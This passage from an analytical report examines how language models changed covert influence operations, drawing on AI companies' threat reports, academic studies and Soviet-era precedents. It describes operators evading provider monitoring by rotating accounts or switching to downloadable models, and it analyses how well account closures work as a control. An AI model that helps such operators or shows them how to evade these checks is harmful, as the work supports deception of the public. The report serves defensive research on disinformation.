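Musser also asked whether an AI company could cancel the saving by catching operators and closing their accounts. In the cost model, each closure takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs the operator $6.84 on average. If the operator's only alternative is to go back to human writers, the company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to make the language model not worth using, assuming that three-quarters of its drafts are usable. Monitoring is much less effective if the operator can download a slightly worse model whose drafts are usable 70% of the time. It can then add at most about $740,000 to the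 cost of ten million posts, because the operator would switch models if it added more.

### How the assumptions have aged

The wage data available in 2023 came from a handful of job advertisements and news reports, nearly all about Russia. The range for α, from 2 to 10, came from programmers using early coding assistants, because no such measurements existed for propagandists. Musser did not set a value for *p*, but cited an experiment in which 16 of the 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were relevant.

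Once nearly every draft is usable, a better model saves little more by raising that share. In the example above, a post would cost 7.7 cents even with a perfect model, and 6.7 cents of that would be the reviewer's wages. The next big saving comes from dropping the reviewer. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would keep one, at least where the quality of the posts mattered. Of his assumptions, this one has held up worst, given that Frenkel and colleagues reported campaigns in which AI agents ran networks of fake accounts with minimal human involvement. Without a reviewer, a post costs only the model's fee, which Musser put at between 0.05 and about 2.5 cents in 2023.

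The assumption about downloadable models has held up much better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Anyone can run these two Chinese models on their own machines, so an American company can't cut off access by closing an account.

The model also covers only the cost of producing short posts, whereas operators now use AI for articles, planning and personnel work, and it leaves out any improvement in quality. Not all propagandists try to save money, either. Musser speculates that managers may prefer not to adopt a tool that makes staff unnecessary if their department's standing depends on the size of its staff.

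### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best measurement of what a real operation gained from AI comes from DCWeekly, which posed as an American news site. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Wack and colleagues had already downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site, and they studied the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023.

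Until 20 September the site copied stories word for word and replaced the source's name with its own. Most came from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often matched stories on Fox News and in Russian state media. A few articles were published with the model's notes to its operators still attached, and one of these, published on the first day, named GPT-3.

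Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They also tested for a sudden jump in weekly output at the date of the switch and found one. But they had no data on the operation's staff or costs, and they could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as the sponsor hiring more people.

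Saved writing time can't be the whole explanation, because copying and pasting already took very little time. The model also scored source articles for importance, which may have made it quicker to choose them. Its clearest contribution was letting the operators add slant. Before the switch, they had to find stories that already had the slant they wanted, whereas afterwards they could take a report from a mainstream outlet and tell the model to make it cynical about NATO or favourable to Donald Trump.

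Wack and colleagues also found that the site's subject matter broadened. They used entropy to measure how evenly each article's content was spread across 28 topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence that the site covered more of them. A second test is easier to interpret. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after controlling for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

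Most of these articles probably served to make DCWeekly look like a working newsroom, which gave cover to the dozen or more invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, that the operation wanted to spread. The study therefore shows that AI made it easier to keep up a convincing front, though it counts only articles and doesn't measure how many people visited the site.

### An agency, one man's script and three Iranian institutions

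The operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude to replace different kinds of worker. LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 invented news sites, used it in place of writers. Its prompts specified a fixed format, an exact length and three or four internal links per article, to raise the sites' search rankings. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and reworked others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The targets included the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

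If each of the 8,913 articles had taken a person an hour, the job would have occupied about five people for a year. An advertising agency can afford five people, but finding five who could write in some 20 languages between them would have been much harder. The model was therefore probably worth more to LKM than the wages it saved. The network still did not gain an audience, and it stayed in Category Two.

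A single operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran an influence operation without a staff. The operator's program used Claude to generate Bengali material in batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image prompts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Other tools turned the text into audio and video for rural supporters with limited literacy, and a second program scheduled YouTube uploads well in advance. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the operation.

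This case is the best evidence that AI lets people who could never have hired writers run influence operations. One person could now do production work that once needed a small studio. The case also supports Musser's doubts about closing accounts, since the operator rotated through 29 of them. At Musser's average of $6.84 for each closure, replacing all 29 would cost about $200. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several Bangladesh-focused channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but it found no sign that they reached anyone beyond those channels.

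Anthropic linked three Claude accounts to Iranian institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, an Islamic Propaganda Office in the city of Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users asked Claude for campaign plans, doctrine manuals, systems of personas, databases of targets and planning papers for ministers, including a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad. Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office.

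That may well be right about the number of planning documents. It is harder to tell whether they improved the campaigns, because a plan can satisfy a minister even if it reaches no foreign readers. People also still carried out the plans. The Mashhad office ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged reports from the security services, and it paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the Iranian activity Category Three. At Radio Lengo Songo, the Russian operator still had employees, and used Claude to score their articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

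### What operators did with the time they saved

Few operators used what AI saved them to check its output. The cases that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy collected for Graphika in November 2025 include Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China that passed off articles from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, as the work of 11 unrelated websites. AI translated and summarised the articles and helped design the sites' logos. Some of the thumbnails still carried CGTN's logo, which any reviewer would have caught. Musser modelled operations in which a person reviews every draft, but this evidence suggests that some operators also save labour by skipping that review.

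Shadow Play, another of these cases, is a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels. By 2023 it had published more than 4,500 video essays with synthetic voices. The channels accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Graphika found little sign of organic engagement. A contractor whose client pays by volume may still be acting rationally in making a careless product.

Sales proposals show that a seller who already had cheap AI text still asked for money to pay people and buy media space. One of the accounts that OpenAI banned belonged to a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user asked ChatGPT to help with plans for covert interference in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The plans included a network of local agents, large public events and paid articles in French-language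 media. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried them out.

### The Chinese operation that kept its staff

The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Officials had reason to exaggerate the effort in their own progress reports, but OpenAI matched several of the reported activities to material online.

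The same reports describe AI being used for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Hundreds of people worked alongside several models, and nothing in the reports suggests that the models had yet reduced the staff. Together they produced a great deal of output that hardly anyone noticed. In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

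In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but by the end of the month the user returned with a status report showing that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found videos from the campaign on one YouTube channel, and in late November the most popular of them had four views. The operation had enough staff to run the campaign without ChatGPT, but it still failed to find an audience.

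Harassment is different because it needs only one person to notice. According to the user's reports, operators provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. They also set up dozens of accounts that copied Hui's name and picture. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone filed the complaints, but in November 2025 X was restricting the real account and the copies were filling the search results. A campaign like this takes many hours of dull work, which software agents could supply most cheaply, and it doesn't have to win over an editor or persuade a reader. Other tactics in the reports would still need people. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, and the user claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident abroad.

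## Language and local knowledge

More staff would not help Varnia if none of them could pass for a Tolmarkian, which takes three separate skills. The first is correct *grammar*, which a diligent student can learn from textbooks. The second is the *idiom* of a particular group. The harbour fishermen may have their own name for the air base, and a writer who uses the official one will sound like an outsider. The third is *knowledge of the argument*, meaning what the group is arguing about this week and what its members take for granted. If the government has just promised to keep the harbour open and the fishermen are now arguing about compensation, a post about the closure will sound like an outsider's even if its grammar and idiom are correct.

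### How operators gave themselves away

Secondary Infektion is the best-documented case of language errors in an influence operation. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) traced about 2,500 posts that the operation published in seven languages between 2014 and early 2020. According to *The Techniques*, a chapter of the same Graphika investigation, the writing in every language except Russian had errors that a native speaker would not make. The writing was too fluent to be machine translation, so the operation probably had people who could write in all seven languages but could pass as native speakers only in Russian.

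Some of the mistakes were elementary. One forged letter from Spain's foreign minister misspelled the minister's name in the signature block. Another, supposedly signed by Jan-Olof Lind, the head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, spelled his surname "Lindt". An article about Islamic State called the group "IG", its Russian abbreviation. The operators also apparently took a screenshot of a blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt and pasted in their own text about election interference, but left Bildt's original headline about Syria above it.

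The worst failure of idiom was in the "Black Defense Foundation", a 2015 blog that Nimmo and colleagues attribute to Secondary Infektion with moderate confidence. The blog claimed to speak for African American activists, but one article said that "Blacks are tired out with living under oppression of whites". It called the United States "our country" but gave a contact address in Havana. Five years later, its video about police violence had fewer than 50 views.

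Nimmo and colleagues compare these poorly made forgeries to the early history of Soviet active measures. The forged embassy memo in Nigeria had the same weakness. Its phrase "wet affairs" pointed to a Soviet author, but few newspaper readers would have known the jargon. A language error can therefore help an investigator without putting off readers. It can also do both, as when Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, came across a Secondary Infektion letter in her name and publicly corrected its formatting and mocked its English.

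### What Russia did to get better writers

In 2014 the Internet Research Agency set up a team focused on the United States and called it the "translator project", according to the Justice Department. In June of that year, two employees toured nine states, including Nevada, Michigan, Louisiana and New York, to gather intelligence, Gizmodo reported, citing the indictment. One of them, Anna Bogacheva, worked at the agency as a translator, Meduza (2018) found.

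It is unclear what information the two brought home, but the agency still lacked some basic knowledge of American politics. Its staff contacted activists online, and a grassroots organisation in Texas advised them to concentrate on "purple states" such as Florida, which either party could win. The staff then began using the phrase themselves. This was common knowledge among people who followed American elections, and the staff needed only a conversation to learn it.

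Good English seems to have been harder to get. In *Prigozhin's propaganda team* (2026), Poliakoff and Toepfl collected 350 CVs that former employees had posted on Russian job sites, and only 14.3% claimed advanced English. Many of these people wrote for Russian readers and didn't need English, so the figure doesn't measure how well the American team wrote. But it suggests that the agency had few other good English writers to add to that team.

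Later operations by people linked to the agency used text written by outsiders. *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) describes three methods used in less than a year. An operation exposed in October 2019 mostly copied posts from real users, so its language was authentic but it had no original message. The next operation employed social media users in Ghana to address Black communities in the United States, as *IRA in Ghana* reported in March 2020. Because English is Ghana's official language, this was a sensible way to avoid the mistakes Russian speakers make in English, but the writers would still have had to learn Black American idiom and local disputes.

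Peace Data, the third operation, hired writers from the countries it wanted to reach. It posed as an independent news site run by invented editors, whose faces were made with an image generator. These editors approached freelancers on Facebook, LinkedIn and the job site Guru and offered up to $250 an article, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Media layoffs had left inexperienced writers with few other openings. One of them told Business Insider (2020) that an offer of $200 an article came in a direct message on Twitter.

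At that rate, 42 articles cost about as much as the Internet Research Agency's average employee earned in 2014. That is expensive for an organisation that could produce clumsy English very cheaply.

Russian operators kept paying for language skill after Peace Data. In Explainer's *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*, a student at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats, described joining the team that wrote for Doppelgänger. The entrance test was a short translation from Russian into English, French, German or Hebrew, and the part-time job paid 100,000 roubles. This is one student's account, but it fits the earlier pattern of paying for language skill.

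### Whether better language would have found readers

The three Russian operations had different combinations of English and audience:

| Operation | English | Audience it could post to | Response in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, around 2016 | Occasional errors | Pages with large followings | 76.5 million interactions on Facebook |
| Secondary Infektion, 2014–2020 | Frequent errors | Almost none | Almost no engagement |
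| Peace Data, 2020 | Largely the work of hired freelancers | A new Facebook page with 198 likes | Mostly single-digit engagement per post |

The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, according to Courthouse News. The agency's English was flawed. One advertisement said immigrants "should prove that they are deserved to stay in the United States". But one report prepared for the US Senate, quoted by PBS, found a "nuanced and deep knowledge of American culture" in the agency's Facebook posts. Readers evidently forgave some bad grammar when a post was funny or touched on something they cared about. Memes also helped, because their short text left less room for mistakes.

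Peace Data had the opposite mix, and hardly anyone read it. But Facebook removed it less than four months after the English page opened, so the case shows only that good English does not attract readers quickly.

It is harder to judge how much language errors hurt Secondary Infektion. Graphika names them as one probable reason the operation failed in languages other than Russian. But the operation usually opened a new account for each post and then abandoned it, so those posts started with no followers. Reddit automatically removed some posts because the accounts were too new, before readers could have reacted to the errors.

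Comparing the operation's few lasting personas helps to separate the two explanations, though only roughly. The "Blue Man", named after his blue-tinted profile picture, wrote at least 226 posts in fluent, sarcastic and sometimes foul-mouthed Russian, and real readers commented on them. A group of personas writing in English and German also kept their accounts for a year or more, but achieved at most an occasional mention in Russian-language media. This suggests that fluency helped, but the difference may also just reflect that a pro-Russian blogger finds more sympathetic readers in Russian than in English.

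The operation's one major success suggests that placement mattered more than fluent English. In October 2019 it posted apparently genuine papers on US–UK trade talks to Reddit, with text saying that "Great Britain is standing on her knees". The leak gained attention only after someone emailed it to British activists and the Labour Party. Labour's leader then presented the papers to the national press, even though the Reddit post was as clumsy as the operation's earlier ones. The papers themselves were in good English because British officials had written them.

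Two pro-Chinese campaigns suggest that poor English was not the main obstacle to influence operations. In 2020 the English videos of the Spamouflage network had language errors and awkward synthetic voices, and Nimmo, François and colleagues saw no sign that authentic users engaged with them. *OpenAI's June 2026 Threat Report* describes a network, probably from China, whose operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese. They had also found a live American dispute to exploit, over the building of data centres. PC Gamer (2026) nevertheless reported in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". The comparison is loose because these may be different operators, but if poor English had been the main obstacle in 2020, we would expect a network with a competent machine writer and a good topic to have done better.

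### What changed in Taiwan and India

The most useful evidence on how AI changed this work comes from people who do it or try to stop it. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda* (not the DCWeekly study of the same name), interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials, researchers and journalists. In India they also interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made the material.

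Character conversion errors used to help Taiwanese fact-checkers identify text from mainland China. Mainland China writes in Simplified characters and Taiwan in Traditional ones, so mainland operators had to convert their text. One Simplified character can stand for several Traditional ones, so a program that converts character by character can pick the wrong one. For example, the Simplified character 发 corresponds to 髮 when it means "hair" and to 發 when it means "to send out". A Taiwanese writer would be very unlikely to confuse the two. Language models choose characters by context, and the interviewees said that AI was helping adversaries remove these errors.

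This clue is lost mainly because grammar and spelling have improved. A correct conversion to traditional characters can still leave mainland vocabulary in place, which a reader in Taipei would also notice. A model can replace that vocabulary too if the operator knows to ask for Taiwanese usage.

Ethan Tu, who founded both the research group Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwanese forum PTT, noticed that some accounts had begun arguing in Chinese on PTT while also arguing in good English with Americans. This made Tu suspicious because he thought real Taiwanese users could not have translated so well and so quickly.

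The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav, who comes from the north of India, hired local staff in regions whose languages he could not read. They used ChatGPT on their phones to translate the local language into English for him. The result was "broken English", he said, but legible, and it let him work anywhere in the country. He still had to hire staff for their local knowledge, but they no longer needed to speak English.

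AI also helped operators join an argument while it was still going on. Shortly before Taiwan's election, a mistranslation in a government alert called a passing satellite a missile. A flurry of posts followed, many of them AI-reworded versions of the same message. Daepp and colleagues point out that troll groups can now respond quickly to whatever people are paying attention to, and content farms can test more messages to see which catch on. Trial and error can partly make up for not knowing an audience, if the operator has some readers to test on.

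Fluent language doesn't help much when a message contradicts what people know about the world. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party as a fake without any technical analysis. She reasoned that CNN and the *New York Times* would have covered the outcry over a real endorsement. Whoever made the video lacked knowledge rather than language skills, because they had failed to think through how the world would react.

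The Taiwanese evidence is limited because defenders can only infer how an anonymous account produced its text. The interviews date from late 2023 and the first half of 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so the interviews probably understate what an operator can get from AI today.

A direct test would mix model-written political posts with posts by local people and ask native speakers of each language to pick out the foreign ones. Daepp and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Dash and others, published in 2025. People were poor at telling AI-varied posts from human ones, and they were more likely to see AI-varied posts than identical copies as a sign of real public agreement. But a post can seem human without seeming local. A Tolmarkian might believe a real person wrote Varnia's post and still be sure that the person was not from the harbour.

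### Where models still fall short

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) examines the problem in African countries, with case studies of Mali and Ethiopia. It warns that grammatical text is not necessarily persuasive in a particular political and cultural setting. The evaluations it reviews show large and uneven gaps between models' performance in English and in African languages, in knowledge and reasoning as well as writing. The causes include a shortage of training text, poor coverage of some scripts, and problems with how models break words into pieces. The resulting factual and cultural errors can make an invented persona easier to spot.

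Models' weakness in these languages gives speakers only limited protection. Platforms' moderation software has the same shortage of data, so it may miss hostile expressions that every local reader understands, or flag innocent ones. Operators can also avoid the weakness by writing in French or another dominant language, mixing languages as many speakers do, or hiring local people to correct the text. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect people and models to work together in these countries well before fully automated campaigns appear there. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries in a 2024–2025 survey, and it poses a further difficulty because scripts have to sound right when read aloud.

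Bad English has not disappeared from Russian operations either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. One of them also made a profile picture for a Telegram channel called "American Observer", whose description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An article on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that the operators promoted, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that coalition the *Ampelkoalition*.

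OpenAI says its models did not write the website's articles, but it does not say who wrote the channel's description. A current model would be very unlikely to produce "hazzy" unprompted, so the most likely explanation is that someone wrote that line without one and nobody on the team knew English well enough to notice. An operator who can't read the target language can't check the text, whether a colleague or a machine wrote it.

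A model reliably supplies one of the three skills, grammar, at least in languages with plenty of written text. It can imitate the idiom of groups that write a great deal online, but it is less dependable for small communities and languages with little training data, where a foreign operator is also least able to spot mistakes. Its knowledge of the argument depends on what the operator can give it. If Varnia's service feeds a model the harbour newspaper every morning, the model can report that the dispute has turned to compensation. But Varnia still needs somebody on the quay to hear what the fishermen say only there.

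## Placement: reaching an audience

With a language model, Varnia's service can produce a thousand fluent articles about the harbour by Friday, but it still has to get a fisherman to see one. In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, thought AI did little to help with this. He said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that operators could generate the content but would struggle unless they could also get it in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

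A stronger claim is that access to real audiences was always the scarcest thing an operation needed. If so, we would expect operators to have waited years for the right outlet or paid a great deal for one, and to reach more people through somebody else's outlet than through their own accounts. Most of the evidence supports this, although some of it does so only because of how investigators measure reach.

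### The AIDS rumour, one outlet at a time

The KGB's best-known rumour was that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. It began as a letter on the front page of the Indian newspaper *Patriot* on 17 July 1983. The anonymous writer, supposedly an eminent American scientist, warned that similar experiments in Pakistan could bring the disease to India. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019), describe *Patriot* as a known front for KGB disinformation, so the KGB did not have to persuade a sceptical editor to print the letter.

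The letter failed to stir up the intended anti-American feeling in India, and two years passed before anyone tried again, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent Bulgarian State Security a telegram announcing a series of active measures on AIDS and asking for help. As evidence, it cited "facts" in the Indian press, which came from the KGB's own front newspaper.

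After that, the story moved into outlets that the KGB controlled less and less:

| Date | Outlet | Soviet control |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1983 | *Patriot*, India | A KGB front |
| 30 October 1985 | *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a Soviet weekly, citing *Patriot* | Complete |
| August–September 1986 | A brochure at the Non-Aligned Movement's summit in Harare, Zimbabwe | Help with distribution, probably |
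| 26 October 1986 | The front page of the *Sunday Express*, London | None |
| 30 March 1987 | *CBS Evening News*, United States, reporting it as a Soviet claim | None |

The story took 27 months to get from the first outlet to the second, and another 17 to reach American network television. By late 1987 American officials had found it in more than 80 countries.

The Harare brochure seems to have mattered most. It contained a study by Jakob Segal, a Soviet-East German biologist, and his wife Lilli. Its message to delegates, many of them African, was that AIDS had not come from Africa. Within about eight weeks, the *Sunday Express* was quoting Segal. In a 1987 telegram, the KGB credited Segal's articles and brochures with "considerable resonance in African countries", though it was reporting on its own work.

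This history is weaker evidence for the claim about placement than it first appears. *Patriot* had real readers, but the story did not spread when it appeared there in 1983. The KGB lacked an outlet that other editors would copy. The public may also have been less frightened then, because AIDS was far bigger news by the autumn of 1985. Selvage and Nehring add that other theories blaming the US government had already arisen in 1983. The KGB contributed the Fort Detrick claim, so historians can use that name to trace its version, much as Warren and Linvill traced the word "Cartier" through posts about Zelenskyy.

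Historians disagree about East Germany's role. Boghardt (2009), in *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, gave the Stasi a large role and drew on the memories of Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in its disinformation department. Bohnsack called the operation "Infektion", and most people still know it by that name. Selvage and Nehring did not find the name in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS. The Stasi had registered the campaign as "Denver" in July 1986. Selvage and Nehring also say that Bohnsack's office was not directly involved.

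They are also more cautious about what the Stasi did for Segal. Wolfgang Mutz, the disinformation department's deputy director, told Bulgarian colleagues that East German intelligence had drawn Segal to the subject, and hinted that it had helped photocopy and distribute the brochure. Segal always said the research was his own idea. About 90% of the foreign intelligence files disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on Denver, so nobody may ever settle the question.

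If Segal reached the theory unprompted, the services didn't have to produce the campaign's most convincing text. In that case, they found a scientist who had already written it and helped put it in front of delegates from across Africa and Asia.

### What access has cost

The French journalist Pierre-Charles Pathé gave the KGB a much smaller but much more powerful audience. Soviet officers worked with him for about twenty years and paid him for articles and political notes. From 1976 they also funded *Synthesis*, a newsletter he edited. It had only about 500 subscribers, but most were members of the French parliament. French counter-intelligence arrested Pathé in 1979, and in 1980 a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

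Writing and printing a newsletter for 500 people cost very little. The hard part was cultivating a well-connected Frenchman whose work a deputy might read, which took Soviet officers years. *Synthesis* would have scored poorly on the Breakout Scale, yet it had exactly the readers its sponsor wanted. Nobody has shown that it changed any of their votes.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western distributors dropped RT and its American channel closed. RT still had money, staff and people who could write English, but it had lost its audience. US prosecutors say two RT employees secretly paid nearly $10 million to Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee, in 2023 and 2024. Most of the money went to a few American commentators who already had large followings. The commentators said they did not know where it came from, and the indictment describes an invented investor presented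 as the company's backer.

Tenet published almost 2,000 videos, which drew about 16 million views on YouTube at a cost of roughly 60 cents a view. Musser puts the average cost of having a Russian operator write a post at 44 cents, so the money spent on Tenet would have paid for about 22 million posts.

The comparison is rough because RT was paying for the commentators' credibility as well as access to their subscribers, and it may have overpaid. Many of those subscribers would also have watched the same people anyway. Still, RT is about as close as one gets to an organisation that lost its means of reaching an audience and kept everything else, and prosecutors say it chose to spend its money on reaching other people's audiences.

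### "Dark Clark": real researchers with an invented boss

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that sought outside audiences in this way while using a language model. The company named the Russian one "Dark Clark" and rated it Category Five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Under the name "Mia Clark", the operators hired, paid and directed researchers (Lautman 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through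 the centre, many of them original research. It concluded that the local staff acted in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Because these reports discussed wage scales and decisions to hire and fire, OpenAI concluded that the group controlled the centre and was not just observing it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

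The International Burke Institute, the Russian-promoted think tank that OpenAI had exposed in August, filled its website with less effort. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operation reached the lower end of Category Three.

Dark Clark's top rating, two categories higher, seems to come from a separate scheme that had little to do with the research centre, rather than from the involvement of real researchers. The operators say that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

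According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet *Extra* then reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet covered it in July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The story went from a Peruvian school to a European politician in about two months. The AIDS rumour spread much more slowly, although it eventually reached far more people. Websites probably explain the difference in speed better than language models do. The operators needed only a short email in official Spanish, and once a school had acted on it, reporters had a real event to cover.

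AI played a larger part in some of the other schemes, in which the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. One fake recording had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia, had an employee of the state water company warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

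It is hard to judge a claim's reach from an official denial. The denial shows that officials had heard the claim and thought it worth answering, but it doesn't show how many other people had already heard it, and some may have learned of it from the denial. The operators' own reports don't help, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular agency, but it noted possible links to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network. Lautman summarises leaked Politology documents, published in February 2026, that describe more than 60 operatives recruiting journalists and paying local outlets to run stories. A separate investigation that July found that Politology was also paying for ChatGPT and Claude, so it apparently didn't regard language models as a replacement for newspapers. Dated financial records would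 be needed to show whether it needed to pay newspapers less once it had the models.

### "Bogus Bylines": one operation, two channels

The Iranian operation comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same operators used ChatGPT for both articles and social media comments. They used it to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. They submitted the articles under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, which about a dozen outlets published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian.

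Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used OpenAI's model for both, and much of the subject matter was the same. The main difference was that editors with existing readers accepted the articles, whereas the operators had to find readers for the comments themselves.

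This is close to a natural experiment, and it suggests that placement is the binding constraint. LKM's results also fit, since its invented news sites carried about ninety times as many articles but stayed in Category Two.

The scale is the weakest part of the comparison. It puts an operation in Category Four as soon as an editor accepts an article, even if nobody has read it yet. Part of the gap between Categories Two and Four therefore results from how the scale defines them.

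Engagement would be a better test, and it shows a smaller gap between the comments and the articles. The comments drew few likes, views or replies, but according to Johnson, the articles often failed to attract many comments or social media reactions either. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is how many people might have seen a link, and probably far more than read the article. Still, most people who read an article about foreign policy never comment on it, so a lack of response is weaker evidence of failure for an article than for a post designed to start an argument.

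The material also differed. A long article takes more care than a comment, and the operators may have put their best work into the articles. Some placements did not need an editor's approval. One invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a better example of an editor accepting the material. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. It has since taken down their author pages.

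### The pattern across 30 operations

OpenAI's claim covers far more than these two cases. By October 2026, the company had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports that operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. None of the first five, exposed in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Few of the later operations scored higher.

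One of the earlier exceptions was a Chinese operation called "Sponsored Discontent", which OpenAI described in a post that the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced. Its operators generated tweets attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. They also translated articles from Chinese into Spanish and got them into news outlets in Latin America and Spain. A model could do the translation, but someone still had to persuade or pay the outlets to publish the articles.

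Thirty operations are enough to take the pattern seriously, but the scale used to rate them gives extra weight to media coverage by design. Skill could also explain part of the pattern, because a team that can get past an editor is probably better at everything else, so its operations might reach further even if it used only social media. The sample is also limited to operations by people who used OpenAI's models and got caught.

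An operation's partnerships with websites can also be fake. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a Russian operation that the company had rated Category Three a year earlier, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. French investigators and independent researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI cut the rating to Category Two. The operation had since turned to AI-made news videos, and one of its YouTube channels had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the videos or the media had cited them.

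Anthropic's cases offer a partial check on OpenAI's pattern, because a different company found them among users of a different model. They mostly fit the pattern. A Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 reached only Category One. A Turkish company with about a thousand fake accounts on X and an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse, reached Category Two. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates paid for a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts and reached Category Three.

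One case fits badly. Anthropic linked an operation against the Iranian government to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled opposition group whose political wing has television, satellite and shortwave radio outlets. The operation spread its material through those outlets and a set of amplifier accounts, but still rated only Category Two. Owning broadcast outlets does not guarantee that anyone else will repeat the material.

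### Radio and state newsrooms

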